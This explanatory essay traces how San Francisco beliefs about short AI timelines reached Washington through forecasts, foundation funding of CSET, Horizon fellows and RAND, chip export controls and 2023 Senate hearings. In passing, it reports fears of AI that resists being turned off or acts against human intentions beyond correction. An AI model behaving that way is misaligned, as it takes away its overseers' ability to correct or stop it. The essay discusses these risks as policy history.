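# How San Francisco beliefs about AI timelines reached Washington's national security and policy circles

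## What short AI timelines are, and how an idea enters US policy

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, usually that of a skilled person or well beyond. Someone with short timelines thinks this will probably happen within a few years. Many people in the AI companies and safety research groups of the San Francisco Bay Area hold that view. By the end of 2025, a similar view had reached federal law. In section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA (2025), Congress ordered the Pentagon to convene its most senior officials and plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".

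The first fact did not necessarily lead directly to the second. Officials can use a term without sharing the belief behind it, and they usually have several reasons for what they do. The people involved also use the same few terms for rather different things, which makes the connection harder to trace.

### AGI and its neighbours

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, collected some rival definitions in 2025. Google DeepMind researchers had proposed a scale of five levels, from matching an unskilled person to beating every skilled one, while others had tied AGI to $100 billion in profits or to 10% growth in the world economy. METR itself settled on AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert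 level, including projects that take months. The earliest definition METR collected, from a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, mentions "industrial or military operations", so the term had a military meaning before Washington took it up.

Most officials use "AGI" loosely, for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. This looseness matters quite a lot, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from RAND, the research organisation that has long advised the Pentagon. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked. In exercises in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines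 that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound like nearly the same event.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. It also runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This definition is more demanding than most definitions of AGI and closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, instead describes a superintelligence as more capable than large organisations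 of people.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which may speed up progress. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later narrowed it to improvement that increases the capacity to improve, as opposed to better performance on some task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents and computers, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. It also cautions that AI helping researchers is not yet proof of a loop that sustains itself. A company's report that AI writes most of its code is therefore not enough by itself to show such a loop.

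### Why people near San Francisco expected it soon

Part of the case for short timelines is extrapolation. AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computing power, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and computing power has grown fast. Genewein and colleagues break the growth into three factors. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year, and at that rate ten years of growth would be a factor of ten billion.

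METR's measurements were influential because growth in computing power doesn't by itself show growth in ability. Its researchers timed human professionals on tasks and found the task length at which AI agents succeed half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and reached nearly five hours for one leading model of late 2025. At that rate, it would reach about 40 hours, a full working week, after three more doublings, or about 21 months.

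AI may also speed up its own development. Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on the next models, and that a generation of AI able to build its successor unaided might be one to two years off. If so, forecasts that simply extend past trends give too late a date. In the extreme case, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Nobody expects that literally. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions in finite systems normally slow growth long before that point, though they also think it is unknown where those frictions begin for AI research.

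There are serious objections to these arguments. If every further step in ability needs exponentially more computing power, tenfold annual growth produces only steady progress. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, think that current language models lack something essential that more scale won't supply, such as an internal model of the physical world. A feedback loop can also exist without causing runaway growth. In the simulations in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback too weak to sustain itself still makes AGI and superintelligence arrive sooner.

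Bay Area researchers also disagree with each other. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nearby safety group, put the chance of it by early 2027 at around 6%. Even the best-known believers came to short timelines fairly recently. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median date for AGI of roughly 2070 in 2018, according to a reconstruction by his colleague Eli Lifland. His median was 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, but by January 2026 it had moved later again, to the end of 2030. Lifland's own median was 2060 in 2021 and has since moved to 2035. Sarma and colleagues sensibly treat the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any particular year as a weak one.

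### A date, a mechanism and a stake

Short AI timelines combine three claims that people in Washington encounter as a single belief. The claims concern a date, such as 2028, the sudden acceleration that follows once AI does AI research, and what happens to everyone if the first two claims are right. A person can accept any of these without the others.

Forecasters treat the speed of progress after human-level AI, which they call takeoff, as a separate question from when human-level AI will arrive. Someone could expect AGI in 2028 and then a decade of waiting for chips, data and new ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days and slow if it lasts decades or longer. Sarma and colleagues note that even AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others that people in Washington read, may be compatible with a gradual takeoff.

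The race framing is the claim that the United States must reach advanced AI before China because the first to get there gains a lasting advantage. It depends on AI greatly speeding up research, or on some other reason the lead would last. Suppose two countries are six months apart. With steady progress, the second reaches AGI six months after the first, which is awkward but hardly decisive. If the leader's AI compresses years of research into those six months, the gap may never close. This mechanism is easy to leave out of a briefing because it is the most technical part of the argument.

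Short timelines raise two main concerns. One is loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. The other is that whoever owns the systems will gain decisive power. Amodei lists these as separate dangers, and they lead to different policy preferences. People worried about control want testing and perhaps a slower pace, while people worried about a rival's power want to move fast and keep chips out of the rival's hands. Many people worry about both, which makes their advice harder to classify.

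In the race framing, a near date for AGI is a reason to speed up, but OpenAI's 2018 charter treats it as a reason to stop competing. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

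Concern about what is at stake in AGI can also spread without a predicted date, so an official who talks about winning the race to AGI has not necessarily endorsed anyone's timeline. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a critical study, observes that military and policy circles warn of an AGI arms race between the United States and China despite doubts about when, or whether, AGI will be feasible. The study treats this as hype, but a more charitable reading is that defence planners prepare for many things they think unlikely.

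### How a forecast shrinks in a briefing

Suppose a forecaster gives these invented odds for the arrival of AGI, counting years from today.

| Year | Chance it arrives in that period | Chance it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 7% | 10% |
| 3 | 12% | 22% |
| 4 | 9% | 31% |
| 5 | 7% | 38% |
| 6 | 6% | 44% |
| 7 | 6% | 50% |
| 8 to 20 | 30% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

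The most likely single year, or mode, is year 3. The median, the point by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of year 7. A colleague correctly passes on that "the most likely year is year 3". A staff member with one page to fill then writes that AGI is "likely in three years", which is wrong because the forecaster gives that only a 22% chance. The official who reads the page drops the word "likely" and says "in three years".

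The error matters for decisions. A security programme that takes five years to build has a 62% chance of being ready before AGI on the original odds, but looks pointless on the shortened version. The shortened version also omits the 10% chance of AGI within two years, which might be the best argument for emergency planning. If year 3 ends without AGI, the official will probably conclude that the forecaster was wrong, although the forecaster gave this outcome a 78% chance. If nothing else has been learned and the 30% is spread evenly over years 8 to 20, the forecaster's median will by then have moved to year 12, which to outsiders looks like postponing a failed prediction.

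Something similar happened to AI 2027. The scenario treated 2027 as the most likely year, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When its authors released a new model, several newspapers compared the old mode with new figures based on median assumptions and reported a delay. Some implied that the authors had once been confident of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to both claims but admits that the old medians were not reported very prominently. In August 2026, in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland still said it was debatable whether "most likely" had meant the median or the mode, so the confusion began with the forecasters. Their forecasts had also moved later, but that didn't last. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the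 full automation of coding moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Amodei's essay went through the same process in a day. He wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out", and that there was a very strong chance of it in the next few years. Fortune (2026) preserved his uncertainty with the word "may". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column with many readers in Washington, made him sound more certain than he had in the essay, reporting his "strong belief that within a year or two" the world would face a country of geniuses.

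### Who makes policy, and with what

The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, without a vote in Congress. However, the next president can revoke the order with a signature, and the president cannot use it to spend money that Congress has not provided. A national security memorandum similarly directs the military, the intelligence agencies and the diplomats. Staff of the National Security Council, the president's coordinating office for defence and foreign policy, usually draft it, and parts may stay secret. The Commerce Department writes export rules, which determine which products companies need a licence to sell abroad. These rules include chip export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, above all to China.

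Congress moves more slowly, except on the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills. That makes it the obvious place for an AI proposal, and the fiscal year 2026 version contained nearly two dozen AI provisions. An advocate may need to convince only a few committee staff to get a paragraph in. Hundreds of members then vote for the whole bill, most without a view on that paragraph.

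Congressional hearings put claims on the public record with a date attached, though they don't make law. Congress also appoints commissions of former officials and outside experts to study a subject and make recommendations. Think tanks such as RAND have no formal power, but they write reports that staff read, run exercises for officials, and employ people who later take government jobs.

### Heard, repeated, believed, acted on

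The people who hold these instruments may have heard an idea, repeated its words, believed it or acted on it. Showing each of these requires different evidence.

Dates help test whether an official had heard an idea. A meeting, transcript or interview can place a document in front of an official, but dates are most useful for ruling out influence. For example, a scenario that appeared in April cannot have shaped a rule that officials finished in January. Shared wording shows that an official repeated an idea, and rarer phrases are stronger evidence. "AGI" proves little because almost everyone in the field used it by 2025. "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" in an official's speech would point directly to Amodei.

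Belief is harder to establish, because people repeat phrases to please an audience or win a budget. The best evidence is an account from a participant who gains nothing by giving it, or conduct that requires a sacrifice. An official who truly expects AGI in three years ought to be reluctant to commit much to a programme that will take ten to produce results.

Judging whether beliefs about timelines led to action requires checking whether other causes would have produced the policy anyway. Sarma and colleagues distinguish measures worth taking whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems, from those that make sense only if it comes soon, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements. A new testing office is therefore weak evidence that anyone acted on short timelines, since worry about the hacking abilities of existing models would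 be enough to explain it. An expensive measure that is useful only if AGI is close is much stronger evidence. A belief in short timelines can also change the timing or size of a policy that would have happened anyway.

Claims of influence warrant caution. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote that it had helped a provision on assessing the Pentagon's AI models survive the final negotiations over the 2026 defence bill. That may be true, but ARI relies on donations and so has reason to think it was influential. Without an account from the negotiators, its claim is unconfirmed. Critics who see a captured government are also tempted to exaggerate such influence, though they want to condemn it rather than take credit for it.

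Section 1535, the provision on the Pentagon committee, is a fair test of the method. Congress defined "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, a term it used repeatedly. It included both versions of the stake by telling the committee to study adversaries' pursuit of AGI and to consider how humans could override AI systems. It set no date, and instead told the committee to look "across multiple time horizons". The list of technologies to watch runs from AI agents to brain-inspired chips but omits the mechanism, the automation of AI research.

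Congress had certainly heard the idea of AGI and repeated it in this section, but it is uncertain whether members believed it. The idea could also fade quickly, even inside Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which described the section to members in April 2026, refers to "advanced AI strategy" and does not mention AGI. The section does require action. The committee must report by 31 January 2027, and its mandate lapses at the end of that year. Someone with a 2027 date in mind might have chosen that schedule, but it could also be routine, since short-lived panels are common in defence bills and the Pentagon regularly plans for distant technologies. There is strong evidence that the idea of AGI shaped this text, but little evidence that short timelines did.

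## Funders, fellowships and think tanks, 2018 to 2023

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, started paying for AI expertise in Washington nearly seven years before Congress put AGI into a defence bill. The foundation gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. From 2019 to 2023 the foundation launched a think tank at Georgetown University, started a fellowship for technical staff in Congress and federal agencies, and gave millions to RAND.

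### A one-in-ten chance by 2036

The forecast behind this money was fairly modest. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The category is broader than AGI, since such a system might lack many human abilities. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would give a figure of at least 1%.

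Karnofsky looked at expert surveys and trends in computing power but found neither very informative. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers he described as close friends: Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They tried to list the main problems that AI researchers still had to solve, and the list did not look especially long. Karnofsky admitted that three friends were not a representative sample. The connection between Bay Area researchers and the foundation's AI budget is unusually well documented.

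This is also one of the few cases where a timeline belief clearly affected a decision. Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have been one of the foundation's causes anyway, but that he would not have given it such high priority without the 10% estimate. He had little reason to exaggerate in 2016, when there was no influence to claim credit for. However, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 allowed for a 90% chance that it would come later or never, so this was not a short timeline. The foundation could act on those odds because it practises what it calls hits-based giving, in which most grants may fail if a few do enormous good. Open Philanthropy described the forecast as "very contentious", and its grantees did not have to agree with it.

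### A think tank for security officials

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why. The foundation thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and may encourage an arms race. It hoped better advice would make them more careful, but worried that CSET might prompt regulation too early.

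The people Open Philanthropy funded at CSET came mostly from national security. Jason Matheny, the first director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. William Hannas had been a senior China analyst at the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy, after a period in Beijing studying Chinese AI. Remco Zwetsloot, another member of the launch team, had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Given its staff and readers, CSET was likely from the start to write a good deal about competition with China, regardless of its funder's main concern.

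The foundation's model of influence came from the end of the Cold War. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the CSET grant, recalls how two foundations paid for work on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991. Ash Carter and his co-authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then helped to draft a law under which the United States paid to dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser was much less sure what law AI needed. Tighter American regulation might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", and it was a reason to fund research, training and advice before campaigning for particular policies.

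Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He went to the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, but Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET. It gave $8 million that January, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists another $38.9 million, which brings the total with the first grant to $101.9 million. CSET's other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant of November 2019, for work on AI and cybersecurity, was $2 million. By 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, and former employees worked at the National Security Council, the White House science office and in Congress.

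### The Schmidt commission's race

Washington was also hearing about AI from another part of Silicon Valley. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created through a 2018 defence bill. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners called for billions of dollars in spending, described China as a peer and wrote, "We must win the AI competition" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021).

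The commission described AI competition as a race, but AGI had little part in that framing. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* rejects comparisons with the race to the moon and instead compares AI to electricity as Thomas Edison saw it, "a field of fields", which implies no single end point. The commission wanted the country to be "AI-ready by 2025", as Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* put it. That date was a target for adopting AI, not a forecast of what AI would be able to do. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) has chapters on warfare, intelligence and the government's shortage of technical staff, and most of this agenda did not depend on AGI arriving soon.

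The two networks overlapped. Matheny served on the commission while he ran CSET, and the commission cited CSET's research. But that is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy shaped the commission's conclusions, because members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries chose the commissioners, and worry about Chinese technology was already common in both parties. The commission matters here mainly because it had told Congress by early 2021 that the United States must beat China at AI. Later officials who said the same thing could have got the idea without hearing it from anyone with short timelines.

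### Chips and the rule of October 2022

The chip export controls of October 2022 are a harder case. Building an AI system takes algorithms, data and computing power. Researchers publish many of their algorithms and data is easy to copy, but computing power comes from physical chips that somebody has to make and ship. Very few companies can make the best chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only seller of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. If more computing power reliably gives more capable AI, a government with leverage over those companies can slow a rival down.

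Saif Khan, a researcher at CSET, mapped this supply chain. Muehlhauser listed Khan's work among research he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, whether or not its author intended this. Khan later joined the National Security Council staff, where Tarun Chhabra, also formerly of CSET, was in charge of technology. Informed advocates of the computing argument were therefore close to the decision.

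On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling certain chips to China. The rule covered chips that reached both a threshold for calculation speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The second threshold matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100 met both. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. The department also restricted chipmaking tools and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories.

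Officials justified all this by citing China's military modernisation, naming weapons of mass destruction, military planning, autonomous weapons and surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and that it needed "as large of a lead as possible".

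China's military modernisation explains most of the rule without any forecast of AGI. The Chinese government encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces, so a ban on military buyers alone would have been easy to evade. Designing nuclear weapons takes supercomputers, and the United States had been blocking chip sales to some Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015. The rule also came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, when few officials were thinking about AGI.

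Military modernisation does not explain as well why officials concentrated on chips for training large models, since missiles and drones mostly run on older and cheaper ones. Someone who expected general AI systems to transform the world would target these chips, but so would someone who expected ordinary military AI to keep improving with scale, or who was thinking of supercomputers. If anything, the restrictions on chipmaking tools suggest a long horizon. Chip factories take years to build, so a ban on their equipment has much of its effect five or ten years later, which would be too late for someone expecting AGI in three.

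It seems likely that the computing argument shaped the rule and that former CSET staff helped to advance it. There is little evidence that anyone had to believe in short timelines to accept the argument. The foundation had set up CSET partly because it feared a single-minded pursuit of superiority, yet some of the expertise it paid for served a policy of keeping the largest possible lead.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

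Zwetsloot had found at CSET that people with technical knowledge rarely had policy experience, which made them risky to hire. He proposed a fellowship, which Open Philanthropy agreed to run on a trial basis and advertised in 2021 for people interested in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. Fellows would get training, help finding a host office, and a salary. The advertisement listed "drafting legislation" among the duties of those who went to Congress.

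Open Philanthropy spent $2,869,940 on the fellowship's first group of 15 fellows in 2022. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Max Katz joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, Julia Pan joined a Senate Commerce subcommittee, and Jess Rogers went to the Pentagon's policy office. Open Philanthropy gave their start date as that summer. None was at the Commerce Department, which issued the October 2022 chip rule, so the fellowship is a poor explanation for the rule.

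Zwetsloot then turned the project into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that most fellows earned $105,000 a year, far less than AI companies pay, and that Horizon would refuse money from donors who wanted particular policies. Its income still came largely from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a listing of the institute's grants, shows $11.8 million from their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2023.

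### RAND under Matheny

After Matheny became head of RAND in 2022, Open Philanthropy funded his work there too. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists $5.5 million in April 2023 for a policy training programme and a research fund. RAND received another $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a further $10.5 million in October, some of it for a new centre on China. The three grants totalled $26 million in seven months, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Gifts continued in later years, including $2.5 million in May 2025 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*).

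RAND's researchers soon became involved in policymaking. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed members of a network of policy groups a plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND also played an important part in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. At an internal meeting that month, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". He was referring to the 2023 controls, so his remark doesn't show whether RAND influenced the original rule.

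### What the reporters found

Most of what the public knows about Alstott's email comes from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico established that Horizon fellows worked for Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity. Another fellow had gone directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing regime. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI.

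This is good evidence that the fellows had access, but it doesn't show how they used it. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Heinrich's office said senior staff always supervised theirs. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) has the same gap. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon's own profiles described one fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as "supporting export controls" and another as researching them inside the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill on chip sales in 2025, had also hosted a fellow, but his office did not answer the newspaper's question about the fellow's role. Someone close to Horizon said the fellows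 disagreed with each other about export controls and effective altruism.

Horizon told both outlets that it has no policy goals and that host offices decide what fellows work on. It also told Politico that it does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. That is hard to reconcile fully with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed "ideological diversity". Applicants probably did not have to hold particular beliefs, but a programme advertised in those terms will attract people who already take the risks seriously.

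The critics' most concrete complaint was about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In September 2023, Matheny joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic, and he left it that December. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who funded the fellows.

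Open Philanthropy replied that it was not motivated by financial gain. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and the foundation's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said its grant to OpenAI had bought no equity. RAND said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings, and that Matheny had no financial stake in Anthropic. Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the companies the critics thought would benefit. The critics thought rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than anyone else, which is plausible for licensing. But the companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it "looks like picking winners". There is little evidence here of a hidden commercial plan. The case for clearer disclosure is stronger, and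 it holds even if everyone involved was sincere.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a different charge, that fear of extinction was drawing attention away from the harms AI already causes: bias, misinformation, and damage to privacy and copyright. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published around the end of 2023, offers some support for this. Representative Ted Lieu said that very few people were asking him to regulate biased facial recognition. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said that her superiors at a Johns Hopkins centre had pressed staff to describe problems as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre denied that its work was directed at existential threats.

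Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered that focusing on catastrophic risks did not mean dismissing other research, and that people had called the organization's pandemic work speculative before COVID. RAND's spokesperson said that analysts could study both kinds of risk. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to the movement, thought the critics ignored the much larger sums spent on issues such as racial bias.

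Raji may well be right about attention, which is scarce in Congress, but it is much harder to show that lawmakers would otherwise have acted on present harms. Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a general law on biased AI in 2023. People worried about present harms also had access to policymakers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the network's sharpest critics, had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights a year earlier.

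The network's supporters and critics agreed that it had grown because so few staff in Washington understood the technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. In 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* still described a Congress that relied on fellows and industry briefings.

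## Hearings and the first executive order, 2023 to mid-2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by the spring members of Congress were trying it out. *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the record of a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2023, includes Senator Amy Klobuchar's complaint that ChatGPT had made up an address for a polling place in Minnesota. ChatGPT's abilities also surprised people who had studied AI for decades. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He was harder to dismiss than a Californian chief executive with a product to sell. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told senators that he used to expect human-level AI in anything from a few decades to a century, but now thought it would take between a few years and a couple of decades.

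On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio. The statement included no date, mechanism or policy, which is probably why people with very different forecasts could all sign it. It also gave officials a short version of the worry that they could repeat.

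### What the witnesses told the Senate

Two weeks before the statement, Sam Altman of OpenAI had testified to a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. Another witness, the AI critic Gary Marcus, pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman then said, in general terms, that the technology could do "significant harm to the world".

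By the subcommittee's July hearing, Blumenthal was talking about extinction and AI that resists being turned off. The witnesses were Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They gave dates for different things.

| Witness | Date | Capability | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May | "may take a long time. I'm not sure" | AGI | An agency to license powerful models, safety tests, independent audits |
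| Amodei, July | 2 to 3 years | AI that could help many more people make biological weapons | A secure supply chain for chips and models, compulsory safety tests, money for the science of testing |
| Bengio, July | A few years to two decades | Human-level AI | Licences, registration of large models, a treaty, research on defences against rogue AI |
| Russell, July | None of his own | AGI | Licences, a new agency, forced recall of models that break the rules |

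In his written testimony (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), Russell quoted other people's timelines, including 5 to 20 years from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared Bengio's prize. Russell doubted that more data and computing power would be enough, and thought AGI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs. He argued for acting early because experts are bad at predicting breakthroughs. He gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This argument doesn't depend on short timelines, and Blumenthal liked it enough to repeat the story from the chair.

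Amodei concentrated on biology, spending little time on present harms or on the long-term threat to humanity, which he thought too abstract to make policy about directly. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the bioweapon-making steps that nobody can find in a textbook or on Google. Existing systems supplied some of these steps, but unreliably. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said that extending current progress two to three years ahead pointed to a "substantial risk" that AI would supply every step still missing, which would put large biological attacks within reach of many more people.

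*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) includes the condition "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", which Amodei left out when speaking. Without it, his description of what happens if companies and governments do nothing sounds more like a forecast. Amodei gave the findings only in outline and offered senators private briefings on the rest, so the public could not check how strong the trend was.

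Blumenthal shortened Amodei's estimate of two to three years almost at once. Though he had read the testimony beforehand, he opened the hearing by putting the worst biological dangers two years away and added that "it may be shorter". Later he said he thought all the witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio corrected him, saying that it could be a few years but also a couple of decades. Amodei put the risks from truly autonomous models further off than the biological ones, though perhaps not by much. Blumenthal wasn't careless by the standards of Congress, and he had the forecasters there to correct him, which an official reading a summary does not.

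### China enters the argument

Competition with China was already part of Amodei's case in July 2023. He wrote that giving up AI in the United States would hand its power to adversaries. But he wanted controls on chips and chipmaking tools partly because a secure lead would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially.

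Senator Josh Hawley was more interested in the first half of this argument. He asked where the chips came from and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, and concluded that the United States had to separate its supply chain from China's very quickly. Amodei agreed that the country should build chip factories faster, because they would take five to seven years and he expected the "very scary applications" in two or three. By those estimates, the factories would come too late for the danger he was describing. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month earlier, thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat these institutions posed, because they mostly built inferior copies of American systems. Hawley's conclusion didn't depend on anyone's AI timeline, and he said the country should have acted long ago.

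Altman's emphasis changed over time. In May 2023 he called American leadership "critical" and asked for a licensing agency. Two years later he returned to the Senate for a hearing that Fortune (2025) described as about winning the AI race.

### Doomsday in a closed room

In the autumn of 2023 Senator Schumer held nine closed AI Insight Forums, at which senators heard from executives, academics, unions and campaigners. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) addressed the 6 December forum, officially titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". "Alignment", the problem of making AI do what people intend, had been a specialist term a few years earlier.

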